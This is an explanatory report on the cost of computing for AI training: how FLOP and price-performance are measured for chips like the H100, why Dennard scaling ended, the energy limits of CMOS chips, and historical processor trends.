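# Computing power per dollar, the end of constant heat density in chips, and the cost of training AI

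## What is measured: operations, dollars, energy and volume

The price of computation is the cost of having a machine do a given amount of arithmetic. It has fallen by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. From the 1960s on, much of the fall came from shrinking the transistor, the electrical switch from which computer chips are built. Smaller transistors were cheaper and faster, and they used less power. After about 2005, transistors continued to shrink, but their energy use no longer fell as fast as their size, and heat kept manufacturers from running chips much faster. Manufacturers turned to chips that do many calculations at once. One of these, the graphics processing unit (GPU), has thousands of parallel arithmetic units and is now the main hardware for artificial intelligence. Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic,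 so the price of computation directly affects how large a model anyone can afford to train.

Two correct figures for the speed of the same chip can differ thirtyfold, because they count different operations. The units therefore need some care.

### Operations and speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.7 × 0.52. Computers store such numbers in a form like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the position of the point, which can therefore "float". Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, so it is measured in FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which manufacturers confusingly write as FLOPS. A chip with a speed of one TFLOPS performs a trillion operations a second.

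Older machines fit this scheme badly. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, listed earlier estimates of computing per dollar. Several of these use millions of instructions per second instead, and an instruction may be an addition or may only fetch a number from memory.

Speed also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. FP32 uses 32 bits per number and FP16 uses 16. NVIDIA (2022), the dominant seller of AI chips, introduced two 8-bit formats with its H100 GPU. One of them uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent (the position of the point) and three for the digits. This arithmetic is very coarse, but going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the throughput, and much of the work in AI tolerates the rounding.

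The H100 also has two kinds of arithmetic unit, general-purpose units and tensor cores. Tensor cores multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and training a neural network consists mostly of this kind of multiplication. The table gives the speeds of the chip's version for large servers, and its speed per dollar at a price of $30,000.

| Number format | Arithmetic unit | Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | FLOP/s per dollar |
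|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | general-purpose | 67 | 2.2 × 10^9 |
| TF32 (19 bits) | tensor core | about 495 | 1.6 × 10^10 |
| FP16 or BF16 (16 bits) | tensor core | about 989 | 3.3 × 10^10 |
| FP8 | tensor core | 1,979 | 6.6 × 10^10 |

These speeds come from NVIDIA's 2023 datasheet, adjusted to exclude "sparsity", which lets the chip skip multiplications by zero where the zeros fall in a regular pattern. The datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity, and the speed without it is half as high, according to a footnote. The table uses this lower "dense" speed, which assumes that the chip performs every multiplication. Dividing the larger number by the price makes the H100 look twice as good a buy as it is for ordinary training.

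In its newer price data, Epoch AI avoids choosing a number format by measuring chips in bit-operations per second, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the format. For the H100, 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second both come to about 1.6 × 10^16, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's score.

All of these are peak figures: the highest speed the chip could reach according to its datasheet. Real work falls short, often because data arrive too slowly from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real workload achieves. For language models, which process text in tokens (words or pieces of words), *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* gives the standard definition:

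utilisation = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second

The number of operations per token in training depends on the size of the model and the length of the text. Each parameter, one of the model's adjustable numbers, takes one multiplication and one addition when a token passes forward through the model. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. That makes six operations per parameter, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, plus more operations as the text gets longer. For a model of 8 billion parameters, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a total of 58 billion operations per token, 13 billion of them from text length. An H100 at 40% utilisation would process about 6,800 of these tokens a second.

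The formula counts only the work that the model requires, so repeating a calculation to save memory does not raise the result. The result also differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that GPU utilisation can stay high while the arithmetic units wait for data.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts utilisation at 20% to 70% for AI training and 5% to 20% for common supercomputing work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming above 40%. In *Mecellem Models* (2026), an account of training Turkish legal-language models on H100s, the medians were only about 19% to 21%, measured against the same peak of 989 trillion. So 40% describes a well-run job, and many real jobs fall below that. The percentage also means little unless one knows which peak it is measured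 against. *Format-Aware Fusion* compares 4-bit training with the chip's 16-bit peak, so utilisation can exceed 100%.

### What a dollar buys

Price-performance is peak speed divided by the purchase price of the hardware, in FLOP/s per dollar. FLOP per dollar is the total number of operations that a dollar buys, whether the hardware is bought and used over its lifetime or rented by the hour. Converting price-performance to FLOP per dollar requires assumptions about how long the chip will run and its utilisation.

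Take an H100 at $30,000, the price that Epoch AI uses for 2023, and its dense 16-bit speed:

989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ÷ $30,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar

Four years contain about 1.26 × 10^8 seconds. At 40% utilisation the chip does as much work in that time as it would in 5.05 × 10^7 seconds at full speed, so:

3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar × 5.05 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar

Utilisation of 20% would halve the answer, and so would a two-year life. Epoch AI assumed a two-year life in its 2023 study, following a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Both lifetimes are defensible, because a chip may still work well after two years but be poor value compared with its successors.

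The $30,000 covers only the chip on its module. Electricity is the easiest other cost to estimate. The H100's maximum power is 700 watts, according to its datasheet. Running at that power for four years would use about 24,500 kilowatt-hours, which at an assumed ten cents each would add about $2,450, or 8% of the purchase price. The full cost of ownership also includes the rest of the server, the network, cooling, the building, repairs and staff. This total matters to a company deciding whether to build a data centre, but outsiders find it hard to estimate because companies publish little about their power, cooling and replacement costs and negotiate large orders in private. Long price series therefore tend to include only the purchase price, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does.

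Rental prices come closer to the full cost. A $30,000 chip costs 86 cents an hour when its price is spread over every hour of four years. A cloud company has to charge more than that to cover the server, the electricity and the hours when nobody rents the chip, and to make a profit. At an illustrative $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, less than half the owner's figure above, but the renter has no building to pay for. Rental prices also include a profit margin that depends on how much customers will pay. For chips that were available only for rent, such as Google's TPUs, Epoch AI's 2023 study worked back from the cloud price by assuming a 40% profit margin, a guess that affects its results.

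### Growth rates

Some authors report progress as annual growth, others as a doubling time (the years a quantity takes to double at a constant rate) or as orders of magnitude per year. All three carry the same information. By the estimate of Epoch AI, which weights each chip by its sales, the performance that a dollar buys grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. To convert:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.49 = 0.693 ÷ 0.399 ≈ 1.7 years

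orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ 1.49 ≈ 0.17

Because growth compounds, a quantity that grows 49% a year doubles in less than the two years found by dividing 100 by 49. A doubling time of T years means annual growth of 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 0.12 | 16-fold |
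| 41% | 2 years | 6.6 years | 0.15 | 32-fold |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 0.17 | 54-fold |
| 100% | 1 year | 3.3 years | 0.30 | 1,024-fold |

Small differences in the left-hand column become large ones in the right-hand column. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for its estimate runs from 36% to 66% a year. After a decade at those rates, a dollar would buy 22 times as much computing power at the low end and almost 160 times as much at the high end. The 49% figure is in constant 2025 dollars; without the inflation adjustment, it is 45%.

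### What Moore's law says

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) observed that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling roughly every year. Most people now associate Moore's law with a doubling every two years. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but a crowded chip is more likely to be faulty, so beyond some point the cost per working component rises. In 1965 that point was at about 50 components per chip, counting resistors and diodes as well as transistors. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 in 1975. He had drawn his trend line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry on the prediction.

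In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, explained why the number of components per chip had increased about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer circuit and device design, chiefly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but little wasted surface remained, so he expected cleverer design to contribute only another factor of four. He therefore predicted that by the end of the decade the number of components would double about every two years instead of every year.

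Moore attributes the popular 18-month version of Moore's law to his Intel colleague Dave House, in an interview quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. House reasoned that chips were doubling in complexity every two years while their transistors were also getting faster. House's version is about computer performance, which Moore's two papers did not forecast.

The name "Moore's law" now covers at least four claims. The first is that the number of transistors per chip doubles about every two years, and this report uses the name in that sense from here on. The second is about the cost per transistor. Intel's *Press Kit* adds that the doubling comes "with minimal rise in cost", which implies that each transistor costs about half as much as before. The third is House's claim about speed. The fourth is about computation per dollar, which is what matters to someone paying for a training run.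 It does not follow from the transistor count, because a chip with twice the transistors may leave its buyer no better off if it also costs twice as much. Transistor counts and speed also grow at different rates. Among the AI chips in Epoch AI's 2023 study, transistor counts doubled every 2.9 years and FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years.

### Energy and volume

Explanations of why chips stopped running faster often turn on "energy per unit volume". People use the phrase loosely, for three different quantities.

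The physical constraint on a chip is power per unit of volume, meaning the energy released as heat in a given volume each second. Practically all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and the cooling system has to remove that heat as fast as it appears. Engineers usually state heat density per unit of area, because a chip is a thin slab that sheds its heat through its face. The H100 draws 700 watts and has an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives about 0.86 watts per square millimetre. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the 700 watts also power the memory beside the processor. Heat per unit of volume becomes the more useful measure when manufacturers stack chips or pack many servers into a rack.

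In 1965, Moore considered both heat and volume. He expected that a computer of the day would "glow brightly" if it were shrunk to the volume of its components alone. He thought integrated circuits would avoid this because they are flat and have a cooling surface close to every source of heat. He added that smaller dimensions would allow higher speed at the same power per unit of area. Engineers later made this last point exact in a rule called Dennard scaling, which stopped holding around 2005.

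The same phrase is also used for energy per operation, although that quantity doesn't involve volume. It is measured in joules and is the inverse of FLOP/s per watt. For the H100 at its 16-bit peak, 700 watts divided by 989 trillion FLOP/s is about 0.7 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* lists the reciprocal for the same chip, 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt. In FP32 each operation takes about 10 picojoules, so efficiency figures need a stated number format, just as speeds do.

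People also use the phrase when they mean computation per unit of volume: how much arithmetic fits into a given space. Per unit of area, the H100 manages about 1.2 trillion 16-bit operations a second on each square millimetre. Energy per operation and computation per unit of volume each need their own measurements, but simple arithmetic connects them to heat:

heat per unit of area = energy per operation × operations per second per unit of area

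For the H100, multiplying 0.71 picojoules per operation by 1.2 trillion operations per second per square millimetre gives the 0.86 watts per square millimetre. The same equation holds with volume in place of area. If designers halve the energy per operation and triple the operations per second in the same area, the chip is twice as efficient but gives off 50% more heat per square millimetre.

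## Physical theory: why smaller transistors began to run hotter

Smaller transistors switch faster, and more of them fit in each square millimetre of chip, so the same area can produce more heat. For about three decades engineers could offset much of this extra heat by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, so that each operation used less energy. In the early 2000s the voltage came close to a minimum that depends on temperature, not transistor size. After that, each shrink tended to produce more heat per square millimetre.

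### Dennard scaling

The standard transistor, the MOSFET, is a strip of silicon with an electrical contact at each end. A third electrode, the gate, lies over the strip behind a thin layer of insulator. When the gate voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, current flows along the strip and the transistor is on. Below the threshold, it is off or nearly off.

A transistor passes a signal to the next one by charging that transistor's gate and the wires that lead to it. Their capacitance (C) is the amount of charge they hold per volt. Charging them to a voltage V and then discharging them turns CV² of energy into heat. Since the mid-1980s most processors have used CMOS circuits, which pair two complementary kinds of transistor so that almost no current flows unless a signal is changing. The switch to CMOS cut the energy used per function more than tenfold, according to the National Research Council's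 *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a MOSFET transistor while keeping it working properly in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). Their method divides the voltages and every length, including the thickness of the insulator, by a factor k. It also multiplies the concentration of the impurities that make the silicon conduct by k. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same. Electrons therefore move at the same speed, and the insulator is under no greater strain.

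The rest follows from the geometry:

capacitance = constant × area ÷ thickness of insulator → (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k

switching energy = CV² → (1/k) × (1/k²) = 1/k³

The current also falls by k, because the same density of charge moves at the same speed through a channel that is k times narrower. The time a circuit takes to switch is the charge it has to move divided by the current:

delay = CV ÷ I → (1/k × 1/k) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k

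So the circuit can run k times as fast. Multiplying its switching energy by its speed gives its power:

power per circuit → (1/k³) × k = 1/k²

The area of the circuit also falls by k², so power per unit of area stays constant. A manufacturer can fill the same chip with k² times as many circuits and run them k times as fast, and the chip will draw the same power. In the words of the 1974 paper, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

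This derivation also shows in what exact sense "energy per unit volume" used to stay constant. When a device becomes k times smaller in all three directions, its volume and its switching energy both fall by a factor of k³, so the energy of each switching event per unit of device volume stays the same. This happens because the energy an electric field stores per unit volume depends only on the field's strength, which the rule holds fixed. Power per unit volume inside the transistor layer rises by a factor of k, since switching events happen k times as often. But the layer is also k times thinner, so the heat reaching each square millimetre of its face is unchanged.

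Dennard and his co-authors tested the rule with k = 5. They compared transistors with a 100-nanometre insulator, typical of commercial devices with channels 5 micrometres long, to scaled-down ones with a 20-nanometre insulator. When they divided the voltages and currents of the larger devices by five, the two sets of current-voltage curves nearly matched, and the threshold voltage had fallen fivefold as predicted. The main discrepancy was that electrons moved about 10% less easily through the more heavily doped silicon of the smaller devices.

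The industry never followed the rule exactly. Supply voltages stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing systems. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) estimated that over many generations the voltage had fallen only with the square root of the channel length. At that rate, shrinking transistors by a factor of k reduces switching energy by a factor of k² instead of k³, and heat per unit of area rises by a factor of k if clocks speed up by k.

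Clocks sped up by more than that because designers divided the work into smaller steps, so that fewer transistors had to switch in turn during each clock cycle. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues at Stanford, Intel and IBM, reports that processors' power per unit of area had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s, and attributes the rise mainly to these performance improvements. Chips were therefore already running hotter while the voltage was still falling, and the end of voltage scaling removed the main limit on their heat.

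### Why the voltage stopped falling

An "off" transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, but electrons at a given temperature vary in energy, and a few always have enough to cross it. Their number falls exponentially with the height of the barrier, on a scale of kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant (not the scaling factor), T is the absolute temperature, and q is the charge on an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts. Lowering the barrier by 26 millivolts multiplies the leakage by e, about 2.7, and lowering it by 60 millivolts multiplies it by ten.

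If the gate controlled the barrier perfectly, leakage at room temperature would rise tenfold for every 60 millivolts cut from the threshold voltage. The National Research Council puts the figure for real transistors at about 1.3 times as large, which is 78 millivolts at room temperature and nearly 100 in a chip at 100°C. When threshold voltages were around 800 millivolts, leakage was too small to matter. At 100 millivolts per factor of ten, lowering the threshold to 200 millivolts increases leakage a millionfold.

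Leakage adds up on a chip with billions of transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that if each of the 80 billion transistors in an H100 leaked 10 billionths of an amp, a typical figure for older designs, the chip would give off 520 watts while idle. In the 2010s manufacturers adopted FinFETs, transistors in which the gate wraps around a raised channel and controls it better. Using the leakage measured in one such device, the same calculation gives about a hundredth of a watt. Designers can give up some of this gain for a lower threshold voltage and a faster chip, but even with a perfect gate, each tenfold cut in leakage takes at least 60 millivolts of threshold voltage.

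Dennard and his co-authors recognized this in 1974, writing that below the threshold the transistor "does not scale as desired". They considered dividing the absolute temperature by k as well, which for k = 5 would have meant running the chip at about 60 kelvins, or −213°C. They rejected the idea because electrons move more easily in cold silicon, which would have disrupted the rest of the scaling. The National Research Council adds that the power and cost of refrigeration usually outweigh the gain. Davari, Dennard and Shahidi discussed the problem in more detail in 1995. According to the forum post *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, they expected it to stay manageable until 2004, which was about right.

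Designers could have kept lowering the supply voltage even with the threshold voltage fixed, but the current that drives a circuit depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 volts and the current is proportional to the excess. Lowering the supply from 1 volt to 0.5 then cuts the switching energy to a quarter but makes each circuit take 75% longer to switch. The closer the supply is to the threshold, the more a further reduction slows the circuit.

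Designers choose the threshold and supply voltages together because a lower threshold wastes energy through leakage, while a higher one requires a higher supply voltage for the same speed. Total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power, a result that Horowitz and his co-authors credit to Nose and Sakurai. The heavy leakage of fast chips was therefore deliberate. For one simple circuit of the time, Horowitz and his co-authors put the best threshold at 182 millivolts with a 1-volt supply and 321 millivolts with a 0.55-volt supply. A small gain in speed required about 60 times as much additional energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

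From the mid-1990s, the supply voltage of processors fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, until the 130-nanometre generation, when it was near 1.3 volts. Ho and his co-authors take about 0.7 volts as typical today. If the voltage had kept falling by a factor of 1.4 each generation, it would have been about 0.045 volts ten generations after 130 nanometres. That is less than the swing needed to change the leakage tenfold, so a transistor would hardly have an off state.

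### The same shrink at a fixed voltage

Dennard himself reworked his rule for a constant voltage in the 2006 paper. Capacitance still falls by k, because the gates and wires are smaller. The voltage no longer contributes anything, so switching energy falls only by k instead of k³:

switching energy = CV² → (1/k) × 1 = 1/k

There are still k² times as many circuits in each unit of area. If they all switch as often as before, heat per unit of area changes by k² × 1/k = k. If clocks also speed up by k, it changes by k². (The electric field is now stronger, which might be expected to push electrons faster. The 2006 paper assumes that losses from the stronger field and from electrical resistance cancel this out.)

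In each generation, manufacturers typically shrank a circuit's dimensions by a factor of 1.4, which halved its area. The table shows the results of one such step as multiples of the previous generation's values.

| | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Energy per switching event | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
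| Heat per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Switching events per joule | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The bottom row matters most to anyone with a fixed amount of power. Over five generations, or about ten years at the pace of Moore's law, work per joule would grow about 156-fold under Dennard scaling but only 5.4-fold at a fixed voltage.

The right-hand column shows that heat density kept rising even with clock speeds held steady, as manufacturers held them from about 2005. Each generation still gives off 1.4 times as much heat per square millimetre as the one before. If the cooling system can remove no more heat than before, only 71% of the chip can be switching at once after one generation, and only 51% after two. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Sandia engineer listed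 the usual responses: turning transistors off, filling space with cooler-running memory, and building specialised circuits.

Another way to save energy is to do work in parallel. Because energy per operation rises steeply with speed, two units at half speed use less energy than one at full speed to do the same work, though they need twice the silicon and some overhead for sharing out the data. This only helps if the task divides into parts that can run at the same time. The main work in training a neural network is multiplying large blocks of numbers, which divides very well.

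The actual outcome was between the columns, because voltages continued to fall slowly. The 2006 paper projected that a modest voltage reduction over two generations, from 65 to 32 nanometres, would let manufacturers fit four times as many processors on a chip, each 32% faster, for the same total power. The chip would do 5.3 times the work, compared with 7.5 times under Dennard scaling. The projection assumed that manufacturers could make transistors with nearly identical threshold voltages. At the time, these varied enough to cause a tenfold spread in leakage, and allowing for this variation roughly doubled the energy per operation.

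### Why stacking chips does not escape the limit

Building upward doesn't solve the problem of a flat chip that has reached its heat limit, because a stack produces heat throughout its volume but sheds it only through its surface. Doubling the side of a cube gives it eight times the volume and four times the surface, so at the same heat output per unit volume, each square millimetre of surface has to pass twice as much heat.

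Chips are harder to cool than cubes because the cooler normally sits on one face. Ten stacked layers that each gave off the H100's 0.86 watts per square millimetre would push 8.6 watts through every square millimetre of the top. Heat from the lower layers also has to pass through the upper ones. In a uniform block cooled from one side, with the same heat per unit of volume, the temperature difference between the hottest part and the cooled face grows with the square of the thickness, so doubling the thickness quadruples the difference.

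Engineers can raise the limit with better cooling. They can cut grooves into the back of a chip and pump liquid through them, or run channels between the layers of a stack to add cooling surface inside it. The channels take up room that circuits could have used, and the liquid still has to carry all the heat out. Shalf and Leland (2015), in *Computing beyond Moore's Law*, named heat and manufacturing defects as the two main obstacles to stacking circuits in layers. Memory is easier to stack because it gives off much less heat than arithmetic units, and most memory devices already used some form of stacking by 2015.

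Stacking also saves energy because it shortens the wires. But if four layers have to stay within the heat limit of one, each can draw only a quarter of the power. The buyer pays for about four times as much silicon and gets more work only to the extent that shorter wires or a lower voltage reduce the energy per operation.

### The energy cost of moving data

A wire has capacitance too, so sending a bit along it takes energy in proportion to its length. When a whole circuit shrinks, its internal wires get shorter and use less energy. But a wire that has to cover a fixed distance, such as from one side of a chip to the other, uses almost as much energy as before. In data collected by Ho and his co-authors, the capacitance of on-chip wires stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. Wires also limit speed. The 1974 paper showed that shrinking a wire raises its resistance as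 much as it lowers its capacitance, so signals take just as long to travel along it, even though the transistors at either end switch faster.

At 0.7 volts, each change of a bit on a millimetre of such wire gives off about 0.05 picojoules, so moving two 16-bit numbers one millimetre takes about 1.6 picojoules if every bit changes. Ho and his co-authors put a 16-bit floating-point operation at about 0.15 picojoules, roughly a tenth as much. 64-bit numbers take far more energy to multiply, but *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law* (Shalf, 2020) found that moving two of them just 2 millimetres still takes more energy than the operation performed on them.

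Fetching data from outside the chip takes even more energy. Reading one bit from ordinary main memory takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80. At its peak, the H100 uses only 0.7 picojoules in total per 16-bit operation, so it must use each number it fetches in a hundred or more operations. Matrix multiplication makes this possible because multiplying two 128 by 128 blocks of numbers takes 128 operations for each number that goes in. Tasks that use each number only once or twice leave the arithmetic units idle until data arrives and use most of their energy moving it.

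Estimates of the wires' share of a chip's energy use vary with the chip and with what counts as a wire. Ho and his co-authors cite a 2004 finding that wires accounted for about half of switching power. In 2014, DeBenedictis put their share at 75% to 90% of energy. By either estimate, improving only the transistors now leaves a large part of the chip's energy use unchanged.

### Landauer's limit and reversible computing

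Physics sets a much lower floor, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. Erasing a bit means that two possible states, 0 and 1, become one. The information about which state it was has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the surroundings as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is again Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, that is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the value in *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026). (Ho and his co-authors print 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2. The slip has no effect on their results, because they assume that a working transistor needs at least ten times as much.)

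A practical switch needs more than the minimum energy because random thermal fluctuations can disturb it. The chance that a fluctuation exceeds an energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at 40 kT. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at nearly two billion clock cycles a second, so if each transistor had this chance of error in each cycle, there would be about 600 errors a second. At 60 kT there would be about one error every nine days. This is why estimates for reliable switching range from about 40 to 100 kT.

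Real circuits use far more energy than that. DeBenedictis estimated about 50,000 kT per logic operation in 2014, including the wires. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on Landauer's scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". These limits will not affect what a chip costs in the next decade.

Landauer's limit also applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate destroys information because three of its four possible input pairs produce a 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from that output. Reversible computing avoids such operations. It can use gates whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs, or it can run a calculation forward, copy the answer and then run everything backward, so that nothing is erased except on purpose. In theory, the energy per operation can then be arbitrarily small. DeBenedictis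 said in 2014 that many respected scientists considered this feasible but difficult, while a few theories still predicted an unavoidable minimum. He said a laboratory demonstration below kT would resolve the question.

Most of the practical saving would come from recovering the energy stored on gates and wires instead of losing it as heat. This requires charging them slowly. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V through a resistance R over a time t loses about CV² × RC/t, so taking twice as long halves the loss. But a slower circuit does less work in the same time, so matching the original output requires more circuits. The electricity for an H100 over four years costs about 8% of its purchase price. If the price rose with the amount of silicon, a design that halved the energy but needed twice the silicon would raise the combined cost of hardware and electricity by almost 90%.

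That trade-off would be more worthwhile if silicon were cheap and power expensive. DeBenedictis expected the first uses to be in spacecraft and medical implants. For ordinary machines, he predicted about 2,000 kT per operation by 2030, a 25-fold improvement on 2014. Many people at the time expected a thousandfold improvement from Moore's law.

### How much room conventional chips have left

The estimate by Ho and his co-authors is more useful for costs than Landauer's limit, because it concerns chips of the kind that manufacturers already make. It covers digital CMOS processors that keep memory separate from arithmetic, run near room temperature and lose as heat all the energy they store. The authors added up two costs for a single 4-bit operation:

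energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²)

They gave each quantity a range, since nobody knows how far it can improve:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches, and wires, per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
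| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which gives roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The paper instead uses many random combinations of values from the ranges. The typical result was lower, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because in most draws one of the two energies was much larger than the other and made up most of the total.

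To compare this with the H100, they converted it to 16-bit arithmetic. The circuitry in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 and got 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a roughly 200-fold improvement. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the range runs from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Rahman estimates that leading AI chips have recently improved by 40% a year. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years from the H100's release in 2022.

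Much of that room depends on improvements that have been slow to come. The lowest wire capacitance considered is a tenth of today's, but capacitance had not changed in 15 years, and the industry's 2022 roadmap showed no reduction in the next 15. The middle of the voltage range is about 0.25 volts. By one argument, practical chips need at least 0.5 volts because of the same leakage and current problems that stopped voltages falling earlier, and at that voltage the wires would use about four times as much energy. The calculation also counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out the energy used to move data to and from memory. A 200-fold improvement therefore looks optimistic for chips of the present kind. The estimate does not cover analogue circuits, computing inside memory or reversible logic, which could go further.

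The limit matters for price because computing can't cost less than the electricity it uses. If we count only the chip and its power, as in the 8% figure for the H100, making such chips free but no more efficient would make computing at most about 13 times cheaper. A 200-fold gain in efficiency would lower that minimum to about 1/2,700 of today's cost, if the price of electricity stayed constant.

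*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, multiplies the estimate by the energy a dollar buys to get a maximum of about 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. It uses the 4-bit figure and assumes electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 × 10⁸ joules per dollar. With 16-bit arithmetic and electricity at ten cents, the same calculation gives about 10²², a hundred times less. According to *GATE*, other bottlenecks may take effect before either limit does.

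## Processor records: from faster clocks to parallel work

Clock speeds levelled off between about 2003 and 2005, soon after voltages began to fall more slowly. The evidence comes from databases of commercial chips. One of the largest is *CPU DB*, which Stanford University's VLSI Research Group released in 2012. It covers 790 processors from 17 manufacturers over 40 years.

### When the trends broke

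A processor's clock sets the pace of its work, and clock speed, measured in hertz, is the number of cycles per second. A core is the part of the processor that carries out a sequence of instructions. Until about 2005, nearly all processors in personal computers had only one core. The table shows a prominent chip from each period.

| Year | Processor | Transistors | Clock speed | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
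| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | 0.74 MHz | 1 |
| 1985 | Intel 386 | 275,000 | 16 MHz | 1 |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 3.1 million | 60 MHz | 1 |
| 2003 | Intel Pentium 4 | 55 million | 3.2 GHz | 1 |
| 2010 | Intel Xeon X5680 | 1.17 billion | 3.3 GHz | 6 |
| 2017 | AMD Epyc 7601 | 19 billion | 2.2 GHz | 32 |

The standard textbook *Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2012) charts the fastest machines since 1978, when the leading minicomputer ran at 5 MHz. Clock speeds then grew by about 30% a year, reaching 3.2 GHz in 2003. At that rate they would have reached about 20 GHz by 2010, but that year's six-core Xeon ran at 3.3 GHz.

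Voltage levelled off at about the same time. Manufacturers moved from 5 volts to 3.3 in the 1990s, and a Pentium 4 of 2003 ran at 1.4. The most recent voltage data are the least reliable, because modern processors adjust their voltage as they run. Their datasheets give only a permitted range, and *CPU DB* plots the maximum.

Power rose from half a watt for the 4004 to about 75 watts for the 2003 Pentium 4. The National Research Council found no microprocessor above about 130 watts up to 2010. That limit was about what people would pay for and put up with in an ordinary computer. The Council described it as the physical limit of air cooling, but NVIDIA's H100 draws 700 watts, and many servers cool it with air, using large heat sinks and loud fans.

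The roughly 30-fold rise in heat per unit of area ended in about 2005, according to *CPU DB*, and could have been much worse. Between the 386 and the Pentium 4, features shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and clocks sped up 200-fold. Capacitance per unit of area grows as features shrink, so the expected change was:

heat per unit of area → 16 × (1/4)² × 200 = 200

Designers avoided most of this increase with measures such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. By 2012 those savings had stopped growing.

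The speed of actual programs slowed too. Hennessy and Patterson track it with SPEC, a set of standard test programs. A later edition of their chart, reprinted in Florida State University's *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1*, gives these growth rates for programs that work mainly with whole numbers:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s to 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years |
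| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
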